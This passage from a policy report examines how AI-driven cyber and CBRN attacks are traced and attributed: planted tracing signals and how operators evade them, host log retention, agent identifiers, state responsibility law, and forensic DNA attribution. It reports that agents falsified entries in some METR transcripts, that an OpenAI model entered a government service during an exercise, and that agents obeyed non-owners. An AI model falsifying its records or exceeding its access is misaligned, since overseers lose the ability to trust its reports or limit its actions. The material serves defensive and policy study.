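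The secret draw matters because the operator may know the whole list. Suppose the list has 30 properties, investigators plant five, and the host reports any session in which it detects at least three. The operator escapes if he suppresses three of the planted five. But he doesn't know which five they are, so he has to suppress 28 of the 30 to be sure of escaping. That would do much more damage to the text his agent relies on.

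### What the experiments found

Chocron and colleagues tested the idea on synthetic conversations, real web pages, and a small hacking agent given fifteen practice challenges. Lexical signals worked almost perfectly when no one tried to evade them. The host's search recovered every reference code from the conversations and every random identifier from the hacking challenges. On web pages, the main difficulty was getting the signal to the model. Some signals disappeared when another language model extracted the text first, but each of the eight best-placed signals still got through more than 60% of the time.

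Filtering out identifiers also made the hacking agent less effective. It solved 46% of its challenges without a filter, 27% with one that removed anything resembling tracking data, and 9% with one designed with knowledge of the tracing method. These results are only partly reassuring, because an operator could instead rewrite the identifiers and leave the rest of the text intact.

The main comparison for semantic signals used five planted properties. The host reported a web page or hacking session if it found at least four of the five, and a conversation if it found at least three. The table shows how often the host found marked material under different kinds of evasion, and how often it wrongly reported unmarked material.

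| Material | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | Unmarked material wrongly reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking sessions | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of properties and alters any they find. This barely affected detection for web pages, which repeat their purpose in headings, menus and text, but it nearly defeated the method for conversations. With nine properties planted in a conversation, targeted rewriting reduced detection only from 100% to 84.7%. It also more than doubled the length of the messages and removed over a quarter of their names and numbers, which could hamper a scam that relies on details such as the victim's bank.

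Targeted rewriting also lowered the hacking agent's success rate, from 39% to 17% with six planted properties and from 31% to 9% with seven. The planted properties had apparently already made the challenges harder, since the baseline success rate was 46%. These tests used more properties than the ones in the table, so they do not show how much the evasion recorded there reduced the agent's success.

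An operator who knows everything except the secret draw can also discard any suspicious material. To be safe at a strict setting, he would have had to discard 84% of unmarked conversations, 46% of unmarked web pages or about 43% of hacking sessions. Some criminals could accept that loss. A spammer with millions of addresses can abandon most replies, but an intruder with one target can't skip half of its pages.

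The experiments support the basic claim that evasion has drawbacks for the evader, but the results may overstate how well the method works. The marked web pages and hacking sessions were longer than the unmarked ones, which gave the classifier more data to analyze, and the researchers did not control for length. They had only 150 unmarked hacking sessions for estimating false matches. They also generated the conversations with a fairly small model, and nobody has yet tested the protocol on a commercial host's live traffic.

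### How many innocent sessions would match

Even a small error rate matters when a host searches a large number of sessions. Suppose a million sessions were active in the time window, and each planted signal has a 1% chance of appearing in an unrelated session. If the signals are independent and the host requires all of them, the expected number of false matches with three signals and with five is:

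$$1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^3 = 1, \qquad 1{,}000{,}000 \times 0.01^5 = 0.0001$$

If these assumptions hold, a search using three signals should match about one innocent session alongside the right one. With five signals, the host should expect one false match in every 10,000 searches.

They don't hold for the semantic signals in the experiments. If a host applied the error rates in the table to a million sessions, it would wrongly report 15,000 conversations or 106,000 web pages. One reason is that the properties were much more common than 1%. In the hacking tests, the classifier found an average of 6.3 of the 28 properties in an unmarked session, or about 22%. The host also accepted four matches out of five. If the properties were independent and that common, about 1% of unmarked sessions would match by chance, but the measured rate was 3.6%. This could mean some properties tend to occur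 together, although 150 sessions are too few to be sure.

A stricter rule produces fewer false matches but misses more of the agents. When the host required six of nine planted properties to match, it wrongly matched 0.2% of conversations, which would still be 2,000 in a million, and missed 21% of the marked ones. Narrowing the time window reduces false matches proportionally. Investigators could also plant a new set of signals later and keep only the accounts that matched both times. This would remove many coincidental matches, but perhaps not a real customer-service line that gets many anxious callers.

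Chocron and colleagues present the result as a ranked list for a host's abuse team to review, comparable to alerts from an intrusion-detection system. This fairly describes what semantic signals can provide. A match on a random identifier is far stronger evidence, because an unrelated session would almost never contain it.

### What the host has kept, and whether to trust it

Chocron and colleagues leave out agents whose operators run the model on their own machines, because the protocol needs a host to do the search. If hosts became good at tracing agents, some criminals who now use hosted models would have a new reason to run their own.

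With a hosted model, the search depends on what the host has kept. The protocol assumes that the host logs the text of each request and answer, with the time, session and account, and keeps the log for a limited period. OpenAI and Hugging Face made the connection on 20 July, eleven days after the first action in Hugging Face's timeline. A host that deleted requests after seven days would by then have lost nearly everything from before the 13th, when the attack ended. A host that had promised a business customer to store no requests would have none to search. If the classifier that produces semantic signals uses the model's internal data instead of text, the host may also need to keep some of that data for a short time.

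Longer retention would help investigators, but it would also leave more private conversations for hackers to steal or for governments to demand. A host can limit this risk by preserving only the sessions from the relevant period as soon as a credible report arrives, and deleting everything else on the usual schedule. This works only if the report arrives before those sessions are deleted, which is one reason delays in reporting a breach matter.

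The search intrudes on users' privacy even though the investigators receive only the matches. To find an anxious caller, the host has to run a classifier over the conversations of everyone who was active at the time. Most of those people have done nothing wrong, and some will have been discussing their health or their marriage. An exact search for a random file name intrudes much less because it reveals nothing else about the sessions that don't contain it.

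Much therefore depends on who may make a request. Chocron and colleagues would allow requests from police, platforms' abuse teams, infrastructure companies and other accountable organisations. The host would check that each request had a legitimate basis, limit the number of requests and keep a record for auditors. It would also keep each request secret from the operator, who could not object. What counts as harm is open to dispute. Chocron and colleagues count agents that harvest a website's content for resale as harmful, and a retailer might describe a price-comparison service in the same way. A government could plant a signal on a page that dissidents' agents were likely to read.

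These risks seem manageable if hosts treat stopping an agent and naming its operator as separate decisions. If an agent was flooding an organization's servers, the organization's abuse team could ask the host to find and pause it, but anyone who wanted the customer's name would need a court order. The police would still have to establish who had used the account, which might have been stolen or resold.

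The protocol also works only if the host is honest. In July, OpenAI was the developer, the host and the operator, so Hugging Face would have had to ask the company responsible for the attack to search its own records. OpenAI came forward the day after it found the connection. Another company might keep quiet, and neither the victim nor the police could tell a dishonest "no match" from a genuine one.

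Independent inspection is a partial remedy. The METR and Redwood investigators spent six days at OpenAI and received over a thousand unredacted transcripts. They took no payment, but they used free access to OpenAI's models that they valued at about $400,000. OpenAI set the dates they could examine and could remove non-public information from their report. METR says it marked any removal that affected its conclusions. It also acknowledges that its data missed a small part of the activity and that it had to rely on often unreliable AI agents because there was so much data.

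METR found that agents had falsified some entries in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, so that the transcript showed one command when the agent had run another. The falsifications were all small, and METR attributes them to the agents' mistaken assumption that the scorer would read their transcripts. Chocron and colleagues assume that an attacker cannot tamper with the host's logs. Hosts that want their logs to serve as evidence will need to store them where agents can't reach them and check them against other systems' records.

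### Standing identifiers for agents

An alternative is to give every agent an identifier that it shows wherever it operates, like a car's number plate. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology began its AI Agent Standards Initiative. Agent identity is one of the initiative's priorities (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026, *Agents of Chaos*).

Identifiers have advantages over tracing when the operator is honest. The owner of an overloaded website could find the agent's number in the site's logs and contact whoever issued it, without planting anything or asking hosts to search their customers' sessions. This would work even weeks later, after the host had deleted its own logs. It could also work for an agent that runs on its operator's own machine, which the tracing protocol can't reach. The number doesn't have to reveal the operator to every website, because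 the issuer could keep the operator's name private and release it only under set conditions.

Chocron and colleagues say their protocol has the advantage that ordinary operators don't have to register in advance or continuously disclose their identity. A universal register would burden the operators of every harmless agent to find a few harmful ones, and even an anonymous number would let websites track an agent across sites unless the number changed regularly. Criminals would leave the identifier off. A bank or an online shop can refuse to deal with an agent that has no identifier, but an attacker breaking into a system doesn't need the victim's permission.

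A criminal could also show somebody else's identifier, which is worse than showing none because it points investigators at an innocent party. In a study by Shapira and colleagues, twenty researchers spent two weeks probing agents that had their own email accounts and could run commands on a computer. The agents sometimes obeyed people who were not their owners, and the researchers found weaknesses that let one person impersonate another. Shapira and colleagues warn against treating a displayed identity as verified authority. An identifier for agents would therefore need a cryptographic signature that the receiving service could check, and even this would fail if someone stole the signing key or persuaded the agent to misuse it.

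Identifiers make the most sense for agents that need a service to accept them, such as those that book travel or make payments. They would probably not have helped Hugging Face. OpenAI meant its test agents to stay isolated, so it would have had little reason to give them identifiers for the public internet. The agents also attacked from a server that belonged to someone else, and any identifier on its traffic might well have named that owner.

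## When a state is legally responsible for an AI-driven cyber operation

Once investigators know who ran an agent, a government that wants to hold a foreign state responsible has to show that international law treats those people's conduct as the state's own, and that the conduct broke one of the state's international obligations. Both requirements come from the Articles on State Responsibility, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. Courts and governments treat most of the Articles as customary law, even though they aren't a treaty. Customary law consists of unwritten rules that bind states because states generally follow them and accept them as law.

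Governments can easily overlook that a state is legally responsible for a cyber operation only if the operation breaks one of its international obligations. Even if Anthropic was right that Chinese state hackers ran the GTG-1002 espionage campaign, China may not have violated international law, because few states regard peacetime espionage as unlawful in itself.

### Whose acts count as the state's

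Under Article 4, a state is responsible for the acts of its organs, including its army, intelligence services and police. The rule applies to junior officials as well as ministers.

Article 8 covers private people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The leading case on control is *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986). The United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, rebels who were fighting Nicaragua's government, and had helped select their targets. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that this did not make the United States responsible for the contras' abuses. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. In *Tadić* (1999), the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia preferred a looser test of "overall control", which a state can meet by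 helping to plan an armed group's activities as well as paying for them. The ICJ declined to adopt that test for state responsibility in 2007, so effective control remains the standard.

A state can also become responsible afterwards under Article 11, if it acknowledges and adopts private conduct as its own. In 1979 militants seized the US embassy in Tehran, and Iran's leaders endorsed the occupation and kept it going. The ICJ held that this turned the occupation into an act of the Iranian state. Praising a hacker would probably not be enough on its own.

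### Retaliating against the wrong state

A state that suffers an unlawful cyber operation may take countermeasures to make the responsible state stop or pay compensation. These are acts that would normally be illegal, such as disabling servers on another state's territory. They must be proportionate and must not involve force, and the victim must usually first demand that the responsible state comply.

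Countermeasures are lawful only against the state that is actually responsible. According to the Commission's commentary, a state that takes them acts at its own risk and may itself be liable if its assessment is wrong. International law has no agreed level of proof for this decision. An analyst who is 92% sure, as in the earlier illustration, would be wrong about one time in twelve. Governments can avoid the problem by choosing responses that are unfriendly but legal whoever was responsible, such as expelling diplomats, which may explain why they often do so.

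### Four versions of one attack

Suppose that the attacker and the medical supplies distributor in the earlier invented example are in different countries, and that the agent wipes the distributor's order records, leaving hospitals short of supplies.

If a military cyber unit ordered the attack and its agent stayed within those orders, the attack is the state's act under Article 4. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) points out that this rule applies whether a person or a machine carried out the individual steps. The state therefore cannot blame the agent, but the victim still has to show that the attack broke one of the state's obligations.

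Suppose the unit told the agent to disable one server at a defence ministry, but the agent went on to attack the distributor. Under Article 7, a state remains responsible when an organ acting in its official capacity exceeds its authority or disobeys instructions. The drafters were thinking of people, and an agent is not an organ. But the attack seems attributable to the state even if the agent is only equipment, because the unit launched it.

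It is less clear that such an accident breaks a rule. Unlawful intervention in another state's affairs requires coercion, and many lawyers think the coercion must be intentional. A violation of sovereignty may not require intent, but Britain denies that sovereignty is a separate rule for cyber operations. The attacking state could also plead force majeure, an irresistible force or unforeseen event beyond its control. Article 23 excludes this defence if the state caused the situation or accepted the risk, and a military that releases an agent known to stray has arguably done both.

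Nayak and colleagues have drafted a treaty clause that would also excuse a state if it proved that the harm came from outside the agent's programmed limits and that the state had kept enough human control over the system. Existing law has no such excuse, so the clause could weaken Article 7. On their own figures, the excuse would rarely succeed. They score human control from 0 to 1 and require 0.98 for a wholly civilian target, but even the well-governed system they invented for comparison scores 0.91. However, they describe the scores and weights as illustrative, and a government choosing its own would have an interest in choosing generous ones.

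The hardest case is an AI agent run by a contractor. If the ministry hired the company to wipe these particular records, the company acted on instructions and Article 8 applies. If a statute empowers the company to exercise government authority, its use of that authority is the state's act under Article 5. If the ministry instead pays a retainer, supplies stolen credentials and names an industry, and the company's agent picks the distributor, the ministry probably doesn't have effective control of the attack, though its role might meet the overall control test in *Tadić*.

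AI agents could make such arrangements more common, because a contractor can pass on a broad goal and leave the later decisions to software. The Commission's commentary says that a state giving lawful instructions to private people does not generally assume the risk that they will carry them out unlawfully. No court has decided how this applies when neither the state nor the contractor chose the unlawful act. Threat reports often call a group "state-sponsored", but sponsorship alone falls short of effective control.

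If an ordinary criminal attacked for money, using a model hosted in another country, neither his own state nor the host state is responsible for the attack itself, because no government ordered it and selling access to a model is private business. Nayak and colleagues exclude the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel company, from their sample of state operations for the same reason, since a criminal affiliate with no legal link to a state carried it out. The distributor's government would have to argue instead that the criminal's state or the host state should have stopped the attack.

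### Due diligence

That argument relies on due diligence, the duty not to knowingly let others use one's territory to harm another state. In *Corfu Channel* (1949), the ICJ held Albania responsible for the damage that mines in Albanian waters caused to two British warships. The Court did not determine who had laid the mines, but held Albania responsible because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

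A duty of due diligence has a great advantage for the victim of an AI-driven attack, who does not need to identify the attacker to invoke it. It also exposes more states to countermeasures, which helps to explain why governments disagree about it. In 2015 a UN group of government experts, including some from the United States, China and Russia, agreed on a voluntary norm that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for unlawful cyber operations. France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan have since said that due diligence is a legal duty in cyberspace. Britain, Israel, New Zealand and the United States have doubted it. The United States, where OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are based, therefore does not accept that it is bound.

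If the duty did bind the United States, it would probably cover the servers on which an American company runs its models, although a court might find that generating an attacker's commands doesn't count as using the territory for the attack. The state would also have to know about the attack. A company's knowledge isn't automatically the government's, and some lawyers would require actual knowledge while others would include what a government should have known. The simplest solution is for the victim's government to send a warning with enough detail to identify the account. The host state would then have little excuse for not getting the company to suspend the account.

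The duty would not obviously require more than that. The Tallinn Manual, a non-binding study of how international law applies to cyber operations, reports that most of its experts rejected a general duty to prevent attacks before they are under way. On that view, a state wouldn't have to make its AI companies build better safeguards. The state also couldn't stop an open-weight model that a criminal had downloaded and was running abroad.

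One incident shows how narrow the duty is. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI said one of its models had entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. Australia could attribute the intrusion to the United States only if American officials had instructed or controlled the exercise. It could allege a lack of diligence only if those officials knew about the intrusion, or should have known, in time to stop it.

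### Three findings in place of one

Governments often announce an attribution as a single conclusion. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) proposes dividing it into three separate findings.

The technical, operational and command findings each need their own proof. The technical finding identifies the state whose system acted, based on several independent traces. The operational finding identifies the unit or commander who configured and launched the system, based on a documented authorisation. The command finding is that the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against their unlawful use.

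Malik and colleagues apply this to NotPetya, a destructive program that spread through Ukrainian tax software in 2017 and caused an estimated $10 billion in damage across 65 countries. It contained no AI model, but it spread by itself once released. They consider the technical finding resolved by the October 2020 US indictment of six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. They cite evidence that includes disk-wiping code from the group's earlier operations, servers also used in a 2016 intrusion at the World Anti-Doping Agency, and the password-stealing tool Mimikatz. The operational and command findings remain undocumented, because there is no public record of who authorised the program to spread beyond Ukraine.

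No court has tested the indictment at trial, so it does not settle who carried out the attack. Anyone can download Mimikatz, so its use does little to identify the attacker. The law, however, requires less than the operational finding does. If GRU officers launched NotPetya as part of their work, Article 4 makes it Russia's act, even if no one ever finds the order.

The command finding matters mainly for prosecuting individuals, which Malik and colleagues acknowledge is also difficult. In *Blaškić* (2004), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges held that a superior must have had information that put him on notice of offences, and that knowing of a slight risk was not enough. The Rome Statute, which governs the International Criminal Court, has a broader "should have known" test for military commanders. But an AI agent working at machine speed may do the damage before its commander has any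 warning.

Separate findings would at least let a government claim only what it can show, but states hide the evidence. The attacker keeps the authorisation record, and the accuser often keeps its intelligence secret. Cyber operations also have no international inspectors like those for chemical weapons. Malik and colleagues could not establish an operational or command finding from public evidence for any of their three cases, which also include Stuxnet, which damaged Iranian centrifuges, and Volt Typhoon, a Chinese campaign inside American infrastructure. *Synthetic APTs* (2026) argues that even the technical finding may become harder to establish as attackers adopt AI agents.

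Nayak and colleagues say any workable standard would have to exclude claims based on classified evidence that the accused state cannot test. They suggest sealed submissions to protect sources, but leave the rule to later work. Excluding such claims would be fairer to the accused, though some governments would probably drop a case rather than show their intelligence to the state they had spied on.

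International courts can partly overcome secrecy by accepting circumstantial evidence. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ let Britain rely on such evidence because Albania controlled the place where the direct evidence would have been. But the Court drew no conclusion against Britain when Britain refused to produce naval orders. An attacker's use of rented servers abroad also supports a much weaker inference than mines in a state's own coastal waters.

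Malik and colleagues would also require a government to notify a legislative oversight committee within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous system. They examined committees in six democracies and found that only the US congressional intelligence committees might lawfully receive such a notice today, and only for covert action. The UK committee generally can't examine ongoing operations, and Australia's can't review particular operations at all. The notice would usefully put some record of the decision outside the executive, but a foreign victim would see only a redacted summary. The requirement also wouldn't help with states whose legislatures don't oversee such operations.

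### The US-China incident channel

After a summit in Washington in September 2026, the United States and China announced a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical except that the White House uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where China uses "AI". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that the two countries would use the channel to alert each other directly to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

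So far the two governments have done little more than agree to have the channel. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that they had not said publicly who would staff it, what counted as an incident or what should happen after an alert. Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen two days later and then announced that they would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) found no details of these. Bessent also said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. Neither government is publicly known to have sent an alert through the channel.

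In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says one likely trigger for using the channel would be an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in the US or China. He says both governments would first need to make large AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on a threshold for passing the reports on.

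An early alert could keep the victim from mistaking a laboratory accident for a military attack and retaliating unlawfully. But it would show that the sender knew what was coming from its territory. A government worried about a due diligence claim might therefore prefer to stop the agent before sending the alert.

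## Attributing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack

A chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack leaves a physical substance behind. A laboratory can usually identify the substance and can sometimes work out where it came from, but not who released it. To identify the attacker, investigators need witnesses, records and intelligence, much as they do after a cyberattack. They also need evidence other than the substance to find out whether an AI model helped the attacker.

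### What the substance can reveal

After a chemical attack, chemists look for the toxic agent, the compounds it breaks down into, and impurities left over from manufacture. If the impurities match those in a government's known stock, the agent and the stock probably came from the same production process. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the global ban, sends samples to at least two laboratories it has approved. It also keeps a record of everyone who handles the samples, known as the chain of custody. An accused government often claims that somebody planted or altered the evidence, and a gap in this record makes the claim harder to rebut.

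Microbes are harder to trace because they reproduce, mutate and occur in nature. Investigators first have to rule out a natural outbreak and a laboratory accident. They can then compare the microbe's genome with samples from patients, animals and laboratories. A close match suggests a recent common ancestor, but samples from many laboratories may match if they share a strain.

With nuclear material, the proportions of different isotopes, which are forms of an element with different masses, can indicate how someone enriched uranium or what kind of reactor produced plutonium. Radioactive decay also gives the material an age. Plutonium-241 turns into americium-241 with a half-life of 14.3 years. If the last purification removed all the americium, the time since then depends only on the ratio of the two:

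$$t = \frac{14.3}{\ln 2}\,\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\text{americium-241}}{\text{plutonium-241}}\right)$$

A sample with one atom of americium-241 for every nine of plutonium-241 is about 2.2 years old. That age can rule out a suspected source that stopped production much earlier.

These measurements are most useful when investigators have reference data to compare them with, but governments keep much of that data secret. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) runs a database of lost, stolen and trafficked material, to which governments have voluntarily reported more than 4,000 incidents since 1993. Investigators can use it to learn that a suitable source went missing, which they can't learn from a laboratory test.

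Radioactive material sometimes leads to the attacker more directly. Alexander Litvinenko, a former Russian intelligence officer, died of polonium poisoning in London in 2006, and police followed traces of polonium through hotels, restaurants and aircraft. In 2016, a British public inquiry concluded that Andrei Lugovoi and Dmitri Kovtun had poisoned him, probably on behalf of Russia's security service. The traces showed where the men had taken the poison, and travel records and witnesses confirmed that they had been there.

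### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001 somebody posted letters containing anthrax spores to American news organisations and two senators. Twenty-two people developed anthrax and five died. The FBI spent 600,000 working hours on the case and interviewed more than 10,000 witnesses, according to the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011).

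Scientists quickly identified the bacteria in the 2001 anthrax letters as the Ames strain, which came from a cow that died in Texas in 1981. This suggested that the spores came from a laboratory, but laboratories in several countries had the strain. A few of the colonies grown from the spores looked unusual and carried distinctive mutations. The FBI had tests developed for four of these mutations and collected more than a thousand samples of the strain from laboratories. Eight samples had all four mutations, and the FBI linked all eight to RMR-1029, a flask at the US Army's infectious-disease institute in Maryland.

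Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the institute, was responsible for the flask. He died of an overdose in July 2008, before prosecutors charged him. The Justice Department concluded that he carried out the attacks alone and closed the case in February 2010.

The FBI had asked the National Research Council, which advised the US government on science, to review the laboratory work. The committee reported in 2011 that the available science could not by itself establish where the anthrax came from. It agreed with the FBI about the strain and agreed that nobody had genetically engineered the anthrax. It also found the mutations consistent with an origin in the flask, but said the link was weaker than the Justice Department had claimed.

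The committee's main reasons were that the FBI had not rigorously examined whether the same mutations could have arisen independently in another culture, and that its instructions to laboratories were too vague to ensure that they all prepared their samples the same way. A missing mutation therefore did not reliably exclude a laboratory. Even if the spores did descend from the flask, somebody had grown a new batch from its contents, so the flask was not their immediate source.

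The committee did not assess the rest of the evidence or say whether Ivins was guilty. The FBI maintained that its case had always rested on the whole investigation, as such a case should, but no court ever tested it. Another reason for caution was that the government had earlier named a different scientist, Steven Hatfill, as a "person of interest", and in 2008 it agreed to pay him about $5.8 million to settle his lawsuit.

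The committee could not determine how skilled the perpetrator was, or whether the preparation had taken days or months. That would matter in a case involving AI, where prosecutors might want to argue that the attack was beyond the suspect's own abilities and that he must have had help from a model. The anthrax case suggests that they could have trouble proving even how much ability the attack required.

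### Chemical attacks in Syria

During Syria's civil war, the OPCW's Fact-Finding Mission could establish whether somebody had used chemical weapons, but had no mandate to say who. A joint body of the OPCW and the United Nations had that mandate from 2015 until 2017, when Russia vetoed its renewal. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted, against Russian and Syrian opposition, to create their own Investigation and Identification Team. Its first report, quoted by Al-Bab (2020), identified the type of aircraft, the airbase and the air force brigade behind a sarin attack on the village of Ltamenah in 2017.

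The team's fifth report, which the OPCW (2026) released in January 2026, explains the team's methods in detail. The report concerns a gas cylinder that released chlorine in the town of Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016, injuring 35 named people and affecting dozens more. The OPCW had held the cylinder since April 2017, but the team did not start work on the case until March 2024.

The investigators considered several explanations, including that somebody had staged the attack to incriminate the government. They had chemists examine the corrosion inside the cylinder, its brass valve and its paint for signs of exposure to chlorine. They also asked ballistics specialists whether the cylinder had been dropped or placed by hand, and had more than 40,000 trajectories simulated. They compared the results with satellite images, 53 witness statements, and videos whose time and place they had checked. The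 team concluded that a Syrian air force helicopter operating under the Tiger Forces, an elite army unit, had dropped the cylinder.

It reached this conclusion on "reasonable grounds", the usual standard for international fact-finding, which is lower than a criminal court's. The team cannot compel anyone to give evidence, convict anyone or formally rule that a state has broken the treaty. It passes its evidence to bodies that can take the case further, including a UN office that prepares files for prosecutors.

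The team has attributed six attacks to the forces of the former Syrian president, Bashar al-Assad, according to SNHR, a Syrian human rights organisation. The deadliest was at Douma in April 2018, where the team found that chlorine had killed 43 named people, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Chemical Weapons Watchdog Blames Syrian Air Force for Douma Attack*. The team can also name armed groups, and it blamed Islamic State for a seventh attack, at Marea in 2015.

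Assad's government never let the team into Syria. After he fled in December 2024, the new authorities gave it access and documents, but poor security and logistics kept it from reaching Kafr Zeita before it finished the report. Its experts thought the site had little useful evidence left by then. AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026) reported in May that inspectors had since found dozens of undeclared chemical munitions elsewhere. Syria had promised to declare its whole stockpile when it joined the treaty in 2013, so these weapons went undetected for more than a decade despite the treaty's inspections.

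### Who can investigate

No international body has a general power to name the perpetrator of a CBRN attack. The table shows what the main institutions could do in late 2026.

| Institution | Routine inspections | After an attack | Naming the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW | Checks declared chemical sites | Can investigate alleged use | Standing team for Syria; can help another member that asks |
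| Biological Weapons Convention | None | A member can complain to the UN Security Council | No body of its own to do this |
| UN Secretary-General's Mechanism | None | Can investigate alleged chemical or biological attacks at a UN member's request | Mainly establishes whether an attack happened |
| IAEA | Checks that states account for nuclear material | Can help with forensics if asked | No mandate |

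Arrangements are weakest for biological weapons. The Biological Weapons Convention has banned them since 1975 but has no inspectors. Negotiations to add a verification system collapsed in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft. Members set up a working group in 2022 that has been discussing verification again and is supposed to finish before the next review conference, due by the end of 2027.

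The right to complain to the Security Council is of little use when the suspect is a permanent member, which can veto an investigation. States can also use complaints for propaganda. In 2022 Russia accused the United States and Ukraine of running a biological weapons programme and asked the Council to investigate, but only China voted with it.

The Secretary-General's mechanism is more useful because he can start an investigation without a Security Council vote. But he has no permanent inspectorate and relies on experts and laboratories that governments nominate. His team also needs permission to enter the country. In 2013 it confirmed that sarin had been used near Damascus, but its mandate did not include identifying who used it.

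National governments would do most of the work of attributing a biological attack, and their rivals would have reason to doubt the results. Even American capabilities, though better than in 2001, are still not fully adequate to determine who is responsible for the next attack, according to the Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense, quoted by Homeland Security News Wire.

### Tracing engineered DNA to a laboratory

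The design of a genetically engineered microbe may offer a clue that the anthrax investigators did not have. Engineers can usually achieve the same result in several ways, and they choose according to their training, habits and available materials. Lewis and colleagues, in *The biosecurity benefits of genetic engineering attribution* (2020), call the combination of these choices a "methodological signature".

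Researchers have trained machine-learning models to recognise such signatures in plasmids, small loops of DNA that biologists use to carry genes into cells. Addgene, a non-profit repository, holds tens of thousands of plasmids and records which laboratory deposited each one. In *Deep learning to predict the lab-of-origin of engineered DNA*, Nielsen and Voigt (2018) identified the right laboratory 48% of the time. Two years later, Alley and colleagues reached 70% in *A machine learning toolkit for genetic engineering attribution to facilitate biosecurity*.

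A public competition in 2020 improved on this again. Entrants had to match 11,351 plasmids to 1,314 categories, nearly all of them individual laboratories. *Analysis of the first genetic engineering attribution challenge* (Crook, Warmbrod and colleagues, 2022) reports that the winning team's first guess was right 81.9% of the time, and its first ten guesses included the right answer 94.9% of the time.

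Investigators might also want to rule laboratories out, which the models did less well. Crook and colleagues combined the four prizewinning models and found that a list of suspects needed 177 names to include the right laboratory 99% of the time. Three of the four models also gave misleading probabilities, which differed from their actual accuracy by an average of 23.5 percentage points. A model's ranking of the suspects was therefore more informative than the probabilities it assigned to them.

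The larger problem is that the competition was much easier than a real case. All the sequences were complete, honestly labelled and of the same general type. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Tracing engineered biothreats with AI forensics* (2025) points out that real samples may be degraded, and that a model trained mainly on plasmids will have limited accuracy on whole pathogens. Some engineering also leaves no detectable trace.

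A model can't name a laboratory that is missing from its training data, either. Laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens are absent from public repositories, and secret laboratories will not contribute. If the true source is missing, the model may rank an innocent laboratory first. Crook and colleagues' dataset had a catch-all category for laboratories with fewer than ten plasmids, but these had all deposited at least one.

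The Bulletin article proposes a government-controlled collection of sequences from high-security laboratories, because the collection would be dangerous in the wrong hands. It also suggests trying to identify the country of origin when the laboratory cannot be identified. Alley and colleagues' work gives this idea some support, as their method predicted the country of origin with more than 75% accuracy across 33 countries. But that test also used plasmids from laboratories that had nothing to hide.

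A court or a foreign government would want to know why a model chose a particular laboratory, but most of these systems can't show that. *PlasmidHawk improves lab of origin prediction of engineered plasmids using sequence alignment* (Wang, Kille and colleagues, 2021) describes an exception, a tool designed to show the stretches of DNA behind each match. PlasmidHawk identified the correct laboratory 76% of the time. Giving up a few percentage points of accuracy seems worthwhile when other experts need to check the evidence.

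As with malware, AI could make these signatures less distinctive if many engineers leave their design choices to the same software. The Commission on Biodefense thinks AI could eventually design agents that existing attribution methods miss, but it also expects AI to improve those methods.

### Records of DNA orders

Laboratories usually buy custom DNA from specialist companies, whose records can show who ordered a sequence and when. Investigators who had sequenced an engineered microbe could search these records for orders that match parts of its DNA.

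GEN's *Open letter in support of mandatory nucleic acid synthesis screening and recordkeeping* argues that suppliers should keep records of synthesis orders so that investigators can trace a threat that gets past screening, even if no single order looked suspicious. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also asked Congress to make screening and record keeping compulsory, according to The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists*.

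American rules on screening nucleic acid orders have changed repeatedly. Government guidance from 2010 was voluntary, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). In 2024 the White House told recipients of federal life-sciences funding to buy only from suppliers that screened their orders. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a revision within 90 days, but the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that more than 400 days had passed without a clear result.

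The replacement appeared on 5 November 2026. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, by two biosecurity specialists at the Nuclear Threat Initiative, summarises the policy's main requirements. Federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, from certified suppliers. These suppliers must check their customers, screen every order of at least 50 nucleotides (the units of DNA and RNA), report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

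It does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that serves only private customers can therefore skip screening and record-keeping, which saves it money. Gammack, writing from experience as the head of a DNA company, says in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that suppliers who skip the checks may win the order.
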